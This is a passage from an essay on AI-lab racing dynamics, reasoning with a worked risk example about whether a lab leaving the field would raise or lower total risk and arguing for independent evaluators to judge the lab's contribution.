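Closing A could raise or lower the total risk. In the earlier example, A contributed 10 of the 100 units of risk and the other four contributed 90. If the others carried on as before, closing A would cut the total by a tenth. But if their risk grew in step with their revenue, it would rise by a third, from 90 units to 120, and the total would be higher than when A was competing. The total would stay the same if their risk rose by about 11 per cent. A's departure might also slow the race, since its rivals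 would have one fewer strong competitor to beat, and that could keep the rise below 11 per cent.

Nobody knows which of these effects would be larger, and A is badly placed to judge because its owners and staff gain from concluding that it should stay. Independent evaluators could help by estimating how much more risk rivals would take if A's customers moved to them, and how much of the current haste is a response to A. If they found that A adds more risk by speeding up its rivals than its safety work removes, giving 8 per cent of revenue would not meet its obligations, because it would still be adding to the danger. The right response would be to slow down or leave.
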